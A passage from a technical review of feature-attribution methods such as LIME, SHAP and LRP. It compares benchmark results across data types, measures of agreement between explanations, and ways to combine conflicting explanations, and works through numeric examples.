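Plain occlusion needs only 74 runs per recording, fewer than the 128 for LIME and KernelSHAP, so its good results don't come from using more runs. But LIME and KernelSHAP have to estimate 40 coefficients from 128 masks, about three per coefficient, so both could improve with more masks. The study shows that occlusion is a strong choice for a few dozen blocks when runs are limited, but it doesn't show how LIME and KernelSHAP compare when they have enough runs for their scores to stabilize.

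For eight of the 15 disturbance types, the localization measures can't distinguish the methods. Harmonics and flicker affect nearly the whole recording, so random scores would also fall almost entirely inside the disturbance. During an interruption, the voltage drops to almost nothing, so replacing that segment with zeros barely changes the input and occlusion assigns it little importance. The same problem occurs in images when a black object is replaced with a black baseline, and it affects LIME and KernelSHAP whenever they fill hidden blocks with zeros.

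### Tables and biomedical data

On tables, LIME won one of the two tests with known answers, *OpenXAI*, and KernelSHAP won the other, the study of heart disease. Neither test included LRP. LRP is often missing partly because the most popular models for tables are ensembles of decision trees, which have no layers to pass relevance through. *Explainability in action*, a 2026 benchmark of LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method on four clinical datasets, chose the model to explain from five candidates, only one of which was a neural network. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, wrongly list LRP as model-agnostic.

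Harris and Grzes, in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, applied LRP to tables but compared it with explanations of random forests rather than with LIME or SHAP. In one of their simulated datasets, the label is 0 if one feature is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise, apart from random label noise. The forest explanations identified this feature, while LRP struggled to identify it in tables of 6, 12 and 30 features.

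LRP may have been right about the network in assigning some relevance to the "irrelevant" features. Harris and Grzes used ReLU networks without biases, in which doubling all inputs doubles all class scores and leaves the predicted class unchanged. If every feature is 0.4, the correct label is 1. Doubling them all to 0.8 changes the correct label to 0, but the network must predict the same class for both inputs. Such a network can only approximate the rule by comparing the deciding feature with the "irrelevant" ones, which average about 0.5.

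The choice of LRP rule also adds error. The study used z-plus, which gives a value near zero almost no relevance, even when the low value is the reason for the prediction, as it is for half the cases in this dataset. LRP's basic rule with a zero baseline has the same weakness, as do LIME and SHAP if they replace hidden columns with zero. SHAP avoids this problem when its baseline is a sample of training rows, because it then compares the low value with typical ones.

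BenchXAI covers a wider range of biomedical data: clinical tables, medical images and signals, and biomolecular measurements. It repeats each evaluation over many random splits into training and test data, so that a method's result doesn't depend on one favourable split (Metsch, 2025, *Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine*). DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients did consistently well across data types, while the results of other methods varied strongly.

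The four successful methods are not all independent, because DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP builds on Integrated Gradients. LIME, KernelSHAP and LRP are not among them.

Speed matters less on tables than on long prompts. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, a 2026 study, timed SHAP on 50 patients and LIME on one. TreeSHAP took between 0.10 and 0.37 seconds for all 50. KernelSHAP took 6 seconds on a logistic regression and 102 seconds on a support vector machine, or 0.12 and about 2 seconds per patient. LIME took 0.07 seconds for its one patient.

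### Faithfulness measures that contradict each other

A benchmark on tables still needs a measure, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that existing measures rank different explanations of tabular classifiers as most faithful. Two measures that Bodria and colleagues describe show how this can happen. One, called faithfulness, removes features and correlates their scores with the effect on the output. The other, called monotonicity, starts from the baseline, adds features in order of increasing score, and checks whether the output rises at every step.

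For the linear model f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, with an input of (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, the scores 4, 2 and −1 describe the model exactly, and SHAP, basic LRP and unpenalized mask-based LIME all return them. Removing each feature alone lowers the output by 4, 2 and −1, so the correlation between the scores and the drops in output is 1. The same explanation fails the monotonicity test, because x₃ is added first and lowers the output from 0 to −1.

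No other explanation could pass the monotonicity test, because adding x₃ lowers the output no matter when it is added. In any additive model, adding a feature changes the output by the same amount regardless of the order, so the result depends only on the model and the input. A benchmark that averages the two measures would mix a test of the explanation with a property of the data.

This is harder to notice because Chen and colleagues also call their window correlation "monotonicity", although it is closer to the measure that Bodria and colleagues call faithfulness. High monotonicity can therefore mean different things in different papers.

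### Results that carry over between data types

LIME fails on single time points much as it does on single pixels in the tetromino images, and the obvious remedy in both cases is to group the inputs. LIME was competitive on a voltage recording divided into 40 blocks. But the number of features can't fully explain this, since LIME had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds with 1,024 points. How well the model tolerates hidden inputs may matter as much, because a gap in a heartbeat can look like an illness, while a face is still recognisable with a few hundred points missing.

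DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP did well on biomedical data in BenchXAI, much as they did on photographs in the study by Klein and colleagues. But GradientSHAP was only average on point clouds, and KernelSHAP beat both methods by a wide margin in one of the tests on FordB.

LRP's ranking depends more on the network than on the type of data. On the same time series datasets and tests, it performed better than SHAP with the convolutional network but worse with the recurrent one. Klein and colleagues also found that LRP's ranks differed strongly between convolutional networks and transformers. A good LRP result on photographs is therefore more likely to carry over to time series if the networks have similar designs.

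Baselines transfer least well between types of data. Zero is black in a photograph and an interruption in a mains voltage signal, and it may be the most informative value in a medical record. A user who applies LIME or SHAP to a new type of data can keep the algorithm but has to choose the baseline again.

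## How far the three methods' results agree in practice

In the broadest comparison so far, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions of photographs almost identically but agreed much less on the words of a text or the columns of a table. How large such a disagreement looks depends on the measure, because some measures compare only which features rank highest, while others also compare their order or signs.

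### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies what they count as a disagreement between explanations. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. To judge disagreement, 21 compared which features ranked highest, 19 compared the signs of those features, and 18 compared their order. Sixteen also compared particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought that the sizes of different methods' scores could not be compared directly.

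Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model rejected a loan application, and a positive score counts toward rejection:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 5 | 4 |
| Income | −4 | −5 |
| Savings | −3 | 3 |
| Age | 2 | 2 |
| Years in job | 1 | 1 |

Four of the measures use only the top k features, ranked by the absolute size of their scores. With k = 3, they give:

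- **Feature agreement**, the share of the top k that both lists contain: 1, because both lists have debt, income and savings on top.
- **Sign agreement**, the share that also has the same sign in both: ⅔, because the methods disagree about savings.
- **Rank agreement**, the share that has the same position in both: ⅓, because only savings is in the same place.
- **Signed rank agreement**, the share with the same position and the same sign: 0.

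The other two measures cover all the features a user cares about. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9 here. Pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, is also 0.9, because only debt and income swap places. Kendall's τ is twice that share minus 1, or 0.8.

One pair of explanations can therefore agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. Agreement also depends on whether a study ranks features by their absolute or signed scores. In this example, ranking by signed scores lowers Spearman's correlation from 0.9 to 0.7.

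Random rankings also score differently on each measure. For two random rankings of n features, feature agreement on the top k averages k/n, rank agreement 1/n, pairwise rank agreement 0.5 and rank correlation 0. A feature agreement of 0.7 is therefore well above chance for the top 5 of 50 features but no better than chance for the top 5 of 7.

### Tables, text and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP with four gradient methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They did not include LRP. The data were:

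- two tables, COMPAS (7 features of 4,937 criminal defendants) and German Credit (20 features of 1,000 loan applicants), each with a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees
- AG News, where a recurrent network sorts news sentences by topic
- 1,449 photographs from Pascal VOC, which a ResNet-18 classifies

When Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of a neural network on the tabular COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but random rankings would show the same pattern. The comparison used the top 5 of 7 features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

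Rank agreement fell as k increased. Random rankings would have the same average agreement at every k, so the decline shows that the methods agree more about the strongest features than about the rest.

Among the four gradient methods, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This happened even with logistic regression, where the disagreement comes from the difference in units described earlier.

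Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more complex models are harder to explain, so the methods may make different errors. That may be part of the reason, but correct scores can also differ when features interact, as theory predicts.

The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues point out that more features allow more possible rankings. Part of the drop in rank agreement is due to chance, since random rankings would average 0.14 with COMPAS's 7 features and 0.05 with German Credit's 20.

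On the AG News text dataset, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, which overstates the disagreement because rank agreement counts only words that both methods put in the same position. If two methods rank a 44-word sentence identically, except that one moves the last word to the top, every word has a different position and rank agreement is 0. The methods still share 10 of their top 11 words, and their rank correlation is 0.87.

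The disagreement looks milder in the rank correlations on AG News, which were between 0.4 and 0.6 for LIME with the other methods and between 0.2 and 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

**Photographs.** LIME and KernelSHAP agreed far better on photographs, where both scored the same superpixels:

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
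| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

The superpixels were the object outlines supplied with Pascal VOC, so most photographs probably had only a few features to rank, which is much easier than ranking 44 words or 80 small superpixels. The result shows that LIME and KernelSHAP can be nearly interchangeable, but this may not hold when images are divided more finely.

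Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for single pixels. The methods' different units may again be the reason. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline, which can be positive or negative after normalization, and SmoothGrad does not. If they ranked the signed scores, this alone could push the correlation toward zero.

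### Two networks that read text

Text classifiers can differ greatly in how well the methods agree on them. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP on a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) and a small transformer (DistilBERT). They explained 500 texts from each of five datasets. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews and sentences from reviews. In MNLI and SNLI, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora, whether two questions are duplicates. These are some of the average values of Kendall's τ:

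| Methods | Network | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, GradientSHAP | BiLSTM | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LIME, DeepSHAP | BiLSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP | BiLSTM | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
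| Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP | BiLSTM | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version, the average rank correlation was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. At 0.11, two methods put only about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. The two SHAP algorithms agreed with each other no better than that on DistilBERT.

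On the BiLSTM, agreement was lower for sentence pairs than for reviews. This fits the theory, which predicts less agreement when the output depends on combinations of words, as it does when a model judges whether two sentences contradict each other. Neely and colleagues ask which of two contradictory words should rank higher, and there may be no single right answer.

Some of the low agreement on DistilBERT probably has nothing to do with what the methods are designed to measure, as the last comparison in the table shows. If GradientSHAP uses a single baseline and adds no noise to the inputs, it estimates exactly the same scores as Integrated Gradients. Neely and colleagues used the padding token, a filler that stands for no word, as the baseline where a method needed one, yet agreement between the two methods was only 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP should also match if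 both use the same single baseline, but their agreement was only 0.45 to 0.60. Random sampling, different settings or the software must account for these gaps.

LIME may itself have added noise, because it used 1,000 masks per text, only about four per token for the longest reviews. But text length can't explain the whole pattern, since with the BiLSTM, LIME agreed better with GradientSHAP on IMDb reviews than on the shorter SST-2 sentences.

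Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge an explanation by how well it agrees with other explanations. They were responding to a common argument that attention weights, which show how strongly a network weights each word when it combines them, are poor explanations because they agree little with other methods. That argument works only if the method used for comparison is already known to be right, and these experiments give no reason to choose any of the five methods as that standard.

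Low agreement still limits how accurate both methods can be. If two methods order 45% of word pairs differently, and there is one correct order, then at least one method is wrong on each of those pairs. One of the two therefore gets at least 22% of all pairs wrong, so its τ with the correct order is at most about 0.55. This limit does not apply if more than one order is correct.

In a follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues report similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations, so Kendall's τ isn't the reason for the low values. Agreement can depend on the task, though. In their experiments, attention and DeepLIFT never exceeded a τ of 0.32, but *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a pairwise rank agreement of 0.75 for the same two methods on a model that summarizes news articles. That corresponds to a τ of 0.5 if there are no ties.

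### Patients and borrowers

Studies of applied models report almost every level of agreement between SHAP and LIME, partly because they correlate different things.

*Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality* (2023) compares the two methods patient by patient. They agreed on whether a feature counted toward death or survival for 63% to 95% of the features, depending on the patient. Spearman's correlation was 0.69 for features that both methods counted toward death and 0.82 for those that both counted toward survival.

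These correlations leave out every feature on which the methods disagreed on direction, which can be more than a third of a patient's features. In the loan example, the same procedure would drop savings and give a perfect correlation among the three remaining positive features. The paper also reports that the average difference in rank was close to zero, but this would be true of almost any two rankings, because every feature that moves up pushes others down.

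In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained an ensemble of five models to predict whether borrowers would default. They averaged SHAP scores over 100 applicants and LIME scores over 50, then ranked the model's 17 columns by each average. The two methods shared eight of their top ten columns but only one of their top three. Two random rankings would share about six of their top ten, and would share eight or more about 5% of the time, so the top-ten overlap is only moderate evidence of agreement.

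Kendall's τ was 0.43, calculated only on the eight columns that appeared in both top tens. With so few columns, a value this high could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The calculation also leaves out one of the largest disagreements, over owning a home, which LIME ranked first and SHAP ranked eleventh.

That case could be explained by SHAP comparing each applicant with an average over a sample of applicants, while LIME compares being in a category with not being in it. Suppose owning a home changes the model's output by w, whatever the other columns contain, and a share p of applicants are owners. SHAP gives owners a score of w(1 − p) and everyone else −wp, so the average absolute score is 2p(1 − p)w. If 10% are owners, that is 0.18w. LIME without a penalty gives every applicant a score of size w. LIME therefore ranks rare categories higher than SHAP does, even when both describe the model correctly.

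Pratama and Tseng also compared SHAP rankings across the five models in the ensemble and found an average τ of 0.78 between pairs of models. Switching from SHAP to LIME on one model seems to have changed the ranking more than switching models with SHAP did, but this is uncertain because the SHAP–LIME comparison covered few columns.

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) reports even less agreement, but its figures are inconsistent. The abstract and results table give a Spearman correlation of 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, while the introduction gives 0.11 as the highest value for any pair of methods. With 12 features, the printed p-value of 0.737 fits a correlation of 0.11, whereas a correlation of 0.24 would have a p-value of about 0.45.

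Twelve features are too few to make either value reliable. An observed correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7. The rankings are again averages over many patients, so they don't show how well the methods agree on any single prediction.

SHAP and LIME may not have explained the same model in this study. The patient-routing procedure that Kishore and Navaneethan describe applies SHAP to a random forest, one of three models in their ensemble. If the rankings came from this procedure, SHAP explained a model that has a negative weight in the ensemble (−1.05), while the other two models have positive weights (3.46 and 3.70).

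Kishore and Navaneethan offer a different explanation for why SHAP ranked high blood pressure first and LIME ranked it eighth. They argue that LIME undervalues features that matter through interactions, but LIME doesn't always do this. In the earlier example with one ReLU, LIME with a narrow kernel gave the two interacting features 0.91 each, while SHAP gave them 0.5 each.

### Indirect evidence on LRP

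Krishna and colleagues' results apply indirectly to one version of LRP. Their network for COMPAS uses ReLUs, so LRP's basic rule, with biases counted, would have given the same results as gradient times input. Like gradient times input, it would have agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients and disagreed strongly with the gradient. These results don't extend to the gamma and z-plus rules, which people are more likely to use on deep networks.

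Klein and colleagues correlated the methods' rankings in LATEC to find which methods are similar. They report a positive correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, but none among KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. They recommend choosing methods from different groups, such as one that scores single pixels and one that highlights regions.

Their text names no correlation between LRP and the other two methods, but their published ranks are enough to calculate one. Each method has a rank from 1 to 17 on each of the eleven faithfulness metrics for images. Correlating these ranks gives:

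| | All 11 metrics | Without sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| LRP and KernelSHAP | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| LRP and LIME | 0.56 | −0.05 |

KernelSHAP does well on the metrics where LIME does well, and badly where LIME does badly. LRP's strengths and weaknesses are unrelated to theirs, except that all three methods get their best rank on sufficiency. Including that metric makes LRP seem to share the pattern.

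These correlations compare the methods' test results, not their heatmaps, and two methods could fail the same tests with completely different heatmaps. The table supports treating LIME and KernelSHAP as one kind of method and LRP as another, but it can't show how often LRP highlights the same parts of an image as they do.

### Noise, settings and questions

Two methods can disagree for three reasons. Random sampling may have made their scores noisy. Their settings, such as the baseline, may differ. Or the methods may measure different things about the model, in which case they would disagree even with unlimited samples and matching settings.

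Running each method twice on the same input measures how much its explanations vary by chance. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, two LIME runs shared only about 11 of their top 20 superpixels. If SHAP and LIME also shared 11 of 20, they would agree as closely as two LIME runs do.

A standard formula from statistics corrects a correlation for noise:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(a · b)

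Noise in the two methods' scores reduces the observed correlation between them to the true correlation times √(ab), where a is the correlation between two runs of the first method and b is the correlation between two runs of the second. The formula assumes that the two methods' errors are independent, and it is only approximate for ranks. If two LIME runs correlate at 0.6 and two KernelSHAP runs at 0.9, the observed correlation would be only about 0.73 even if the noise-free scores were identical. An observed value of 0.66 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.9.

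Krishna and colleagues largely ruled out sampling noise as the cause of disagreement on tabular data. For COMPAS, KernelSHAP used all 128 possible masks, so its Shapley values were exact. LIME used 3,000 samples, and adding more did not change its scores significantly. The remaining disagreement must come mostly from the methods' settings or from differences in what they measure.

Their check is weaker for text. They used 500 masks per sentence because the scores changed little beyond that number, but they measured the change by the distance between whole lists of scores, which depends mostly on a few words with large scores. Many of the 44 words in an average sentence probably have scores near zero, and tiny changes can reorder those words and lower the rank correlation while barely changing the distance.

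A researcher can check whether settings explain a disagreement by changing one setting of one method and seeing how much its ranking changes. If replacing KernelSHAP's zero baseline with a sample of training rows changes its ranking as much as switching to LIME does, the disagreement between the two methods is not evidence that they offer different information. The comparison on photographs comes closest to matched settings, because both methods scored the same superpixels. Their high agreement there suggests that LIME's kernel and penalty made little difference to the ranking.

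Neely and colleagues' results show that noise, settings or software can greatly affect agreement on DistilBERT, but they don't show which of these is responsible. The studies of borrowers and diabetes patients can't separate any of the causes, because they averaged over different people or possibly explained different models, and they had too few features to measure agreement precisely.

Only the photographs therefore give good evidence that two of the methods are redundant. On images with a few large superpixels, LIME's ranking adds little to KernelSHAP's. The low correlations on tables and text don't show that the methods are complementary there, since noise in one of them could also lower the correlation.

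### What people do when explanations conflict

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction. The researchers ran a second study to find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, with 13 participants from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and said whether the explanations in each pair disagreed and which one they would rely on.

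The participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. That figure is not an estimate of how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement.

When explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method itself, such as its theory or how recently its paper had appeared. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23% of cases, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data better.

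None of these reasons is a test of whether the explanation is right about the model. Relying on intuition is particularly risky when the purpose is to find a model's mistakes, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model should look wrong. One participant noticed this and took an explanation that relied only on age and race as a possible sign of biased data. Neely and colleagues (2022) nevertheless recommend having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, which can show whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

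Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle the conflict, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues' figure of 86% who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore represents 12 of these 14 people.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reports an experiment in which fraud analysts worked on real transactions with explanations from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for ensembles of decision trees. Each explanation listed six features. LIME and SHAP shared 41% of their features, or about two and a half of the six. SHAP shared 53% with TreeInterpreter, while LIME shared only 23.5% with it.

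LIME's explanations seemed to make the analysts agree with each other more. This may not be a benefit, because an explanation that lists the same few features for every transaction could also make analysts agree without making them more accurate.

Krishna and colleagues recorded which explanation people preferred, so their study can't show whether people benefit from seeing two. To test that, researchers could give one group LIME explanations, another SHAP and a third both, and then compare how many decisions each group gets right.

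Showing people every disagreement may not help them either. Kishore and Navaneethan propose warning doctors whenever a feature's SHAP rank differs by more than three places from its rank under permutation importance. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when a feature's values are shuffled across all patients. For the about 72% of patients without blood-test results, the system flags 10 of the 12 features every time. Doctors see the same warning for each of these patients, so they can't use it to tell which explanations to doubt.

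## Ways to combine explanations and when averaging can help

A user with two conflicting attributions can combine them into an aggregate explanation by averaging the scores, giving the better method more weight or merging the ranks. Other options are to look for groups of inputs on which the methods agree, retrain the model so that its explanations agree more often, or keep both attributions and use each for the question it suits.

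Most of the examples below reuse the model ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.8x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) there, and LRP's basic rule gives (1, 1, 0.8).

### Averages, weights and merged ranks

The simplest aggregate is the mean of the methods' scores, which is (0.75, 0.75, 0.8) in the example. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, call this AGG-Mean. They also propose AGG-Var, which lowers the scores that the methods disagree about:

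AGG-Var score of feature i = mean score of feature i / (σᵢ + ε)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores for that feature, and ε is a constant that keeps the division stable. Rieger and Hansen set ε to ten times the average σ. With that setting, x₃'s lead over x₁ in the example grows from 7% to 23%, because the methods agree only on x₃. The methods disagree on x₁ and x₂ because those two features interact, so AGG-Var gives less weight to the features that interact.

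A weighted average gives some methods more influence than others, and there are several ways to choose the weights.

Explanation methods can also be weighted by a quality measure. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) describe one such approach, Autoweighted, in *NormEnsembleXAI*. In their version, an explanation method gets more weight if its scores change little when the image gets noisier or when another model replaces the original. Neither property is the same as faithfulness to the model. An edge detector, for example, would pass the second test perfectly because it ignores the model.

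**From human outlines.** SupervisedXAI, which they also describe, uses hand-drawn object outlines to train a regression that predicts from the methods' scores which pixels belong to the object. Because the regression is trained to locate the object, it would learn to move the scores to the locomotive even for the earlier classifier, which recognises trains by the rails.

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* uses optimization to choose new weights for combining the explanations of each prediction. The method works with any measure defined as the average squared difference between a linear function of the feature scores and a target value. For faithfulness, the scores of the hidden features should sum to the drop in the model's output caused by hiding them. Finding the weights is then a quadratic problem, which standard software solves efficiently.

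The table shows this faithfulness measure for the example, with the squared error averaged over all four ways to hide or keep x₁ and x₂.

| | Drop if one is hidden | Drop if both are hidden | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 | 1 | |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.094 |
| Best weights (⅔ SHAP, ⅓ LRP) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.083 |

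Here even the plain average beats both methods. But the choice of measure matters a lot, because an attribution that never changes, whatever the input, would score best on robustness alone.

**Merging ranks** avoids the need for a common scale. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine LIME, SHAP and Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule. Their procedure has three steps:

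1. Grade each method's ranking on complexity, faithfulness and stability.
2. Turn the grades into a weight. One option, TOPSIS, uses d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻), where d⁺ is the distance to the best grades that any of the methods got and d⁻ is the distance to the worst.
3. Give each feature the method's weight divided by the square of its rank, and add up these points over the methods.

The method used to combine explanations can change the final order of the features. If tied features share their average rank, SHAP ranks x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 2.5, 2.5 and 1, while LRP ranks them at 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie at 2. Adding the inverse squared ranks with equal weights gives x₃ 1.11 points and the other two 0.60 each, because this method gives a first place much more weight than lower ranks.

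A drawback of TOPSIS weights is that if one of two methods is better on every measure, even by a tiny amount, it gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. Chatterjee and colleagues mainly want the aggregate to avoid the worst value on any measure, which is much easier than beating the best method.

### Scale, signs and feature units

Score sizes from different methods are hard to compare, as the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues pointed out, so most aggregation methods normalize the scores first. Normalization can change the result more than the averaging does.

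Rieger and Hansen scale each heatmap so that its scores sum to one. This works if all the scores are positive, and for ImageNet they kept only the positive ones. With mixed signs, the sum can be close to zero, so that scores of 3 and −2.9 would become 30 and −29. If the sum were negative, every sign would flip. When Popoola and Sheppard (2026) combine SHAP and LIME in *MESD*, they avoid both problems with signed L1 normalization, which divides by the sum of the absolute scores and keeps the signs.

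Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues compare three other formulas:

- normal standardization: (score − mean) / standard deviation
- robust standardization: (score − median) / interquartile range
- second-moment scaling: score / standard deviation

They calculate the statistics for each method over a whole dataset, and they warn that subtracting the mean or median can change a score's sign. The example shows how badly this can go if we treat its three scores as the whole dataset:

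| | SHAP | LRP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.8 |
| Scaled to sum to one | 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.37 |
| Normal standardization | −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both methods find that all three features raise the output. After standardization, their average gives every feature a score of zero.

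Taking absolute values loses the direction instead. In the earlier loan example, one method gave savings a score of −3 and the other gave it 3. The signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3, and neither average shows that the methods contradict each other.

Normalization can also conflict with the measure used to choose the weights. SHAP's scores in the example sum to 1.8, which equals the rise in the model's output. Dividing them by the largest score gives (0.625, 0.625, 1), which sums to 2.25. *Provably Better Explanations* assumes scores between 0 and 1, but its faithfulness measure compares their sums with changes in the output. Unless the outputs are rescaled to match, a correct attribution can be rated less faithful than a wrong one with the right scale.

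Pixel scores and superpixel scores must also be on the same grid before they are averaged. In the earlier example with six pixels, the pixel method gave 6, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the superpixel method gave 6 and 3. Copying each superpixel's score to its three pixels would triple the total from 9 to 27. Dividing the score equally among the three pixels keeps the total at 9 and gives 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. Averaging these with the pixel scores gives 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which blurs a correct pixel map. Summing the pixel scores within each superpixel instead gives 6 and 3, which matches the superpixel method, so the average is exact. This loses the pixel method's detail within each superpixel, but the superpixel method has no detail at that level.

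Copying a superpixel's score to each of its pixels gives larger superpixels more total weight. If two superpixels have the same score, one with 100 pixels gets ten times the total of one with 10, and scaling the heatmap to sum to one doesn't correct this.

### When the average has a smaller error

Averaging comes with a guarantee for squared error:

error of the average = mean error of the methods − mean squared distance of the methods from their average

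Krogh and Vedelsby proved this in 1994 for averaged predictions, as *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) recounts. Rieger and Hansen apply it to heatmaps by assuming that a "true" explanation exists. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof for weighted averages. The proof expresses each method's error as the average's error plus the method's deviation from the average, then squares the sum. The cross terms cancel because the weighted deviations add to zero.

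Suppose SHAP's scores are the target in the example. SHAP's squared error is then 0. LRP is off by 0.5 on two features, so its squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the mean of the two methods' errors is 0.25. Each method's squared distance from the averaged explanation is 0.125, so the averaged explanation's squared error is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

The average's error can never exceed the mean error of the individual methods, because squared distances can't be negative, but it can exceed the best method's error, as it does here. With two methods, the average beats the better one only if the squared distance between them is more than twice the difference between their errors. Here the squared distance is 0.5 and would have to exceed 1. A user can measure the distance between two attributions but can't measure their errors unless the target is known, so they can't conclude from disagreement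 alone that averaging will help.

Averaging works best on random errors that have little to do with each other. If M methods all have errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation c, the variance of the average's error is

s²(c + (1 − c)/M)

Averaging three methods multiplies the variance by 0.93 if c is 0.9 and by 0.40 if c is 0.1. Adding more methods never lowers this factor below c.

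The correlation c is between the methods' errors, not between their scores. Two accurate methods have highly correlated scores even if their small errors are unrelated. The rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs therefore doesn't determine how much averaging them would help. But related methods often share errors. The twelve methods that Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues combined include both KernelSHAP and Shapley Value Sampling, which estimate the same quantity, so an equally weighted average counts that quantity twice.

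The formula also assumes that the methods are equally noisy. If one method has an error variance of 1 and the other 4, and their errors are independent, the plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better method alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would lower the variance to 0.8, but choosing them requires knowing how noisy each method is.

Drawing more samples is a simpler way to reduce LIME's sampling noise. Averaging three independent runs cuts the noise variance to a third, and one run with three times as many masks does about the same.

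Averaging doesn't cancel an error that all the methods share. If LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all replace hidden pixels with black, all three will miss a black object, and so will their average. In the earlier suppressor example, SHAP, basic LRP and unpenalized mask-based LIME all gave the same large score to a feature that contained only noise, so averaging them leaves that score unchanged.

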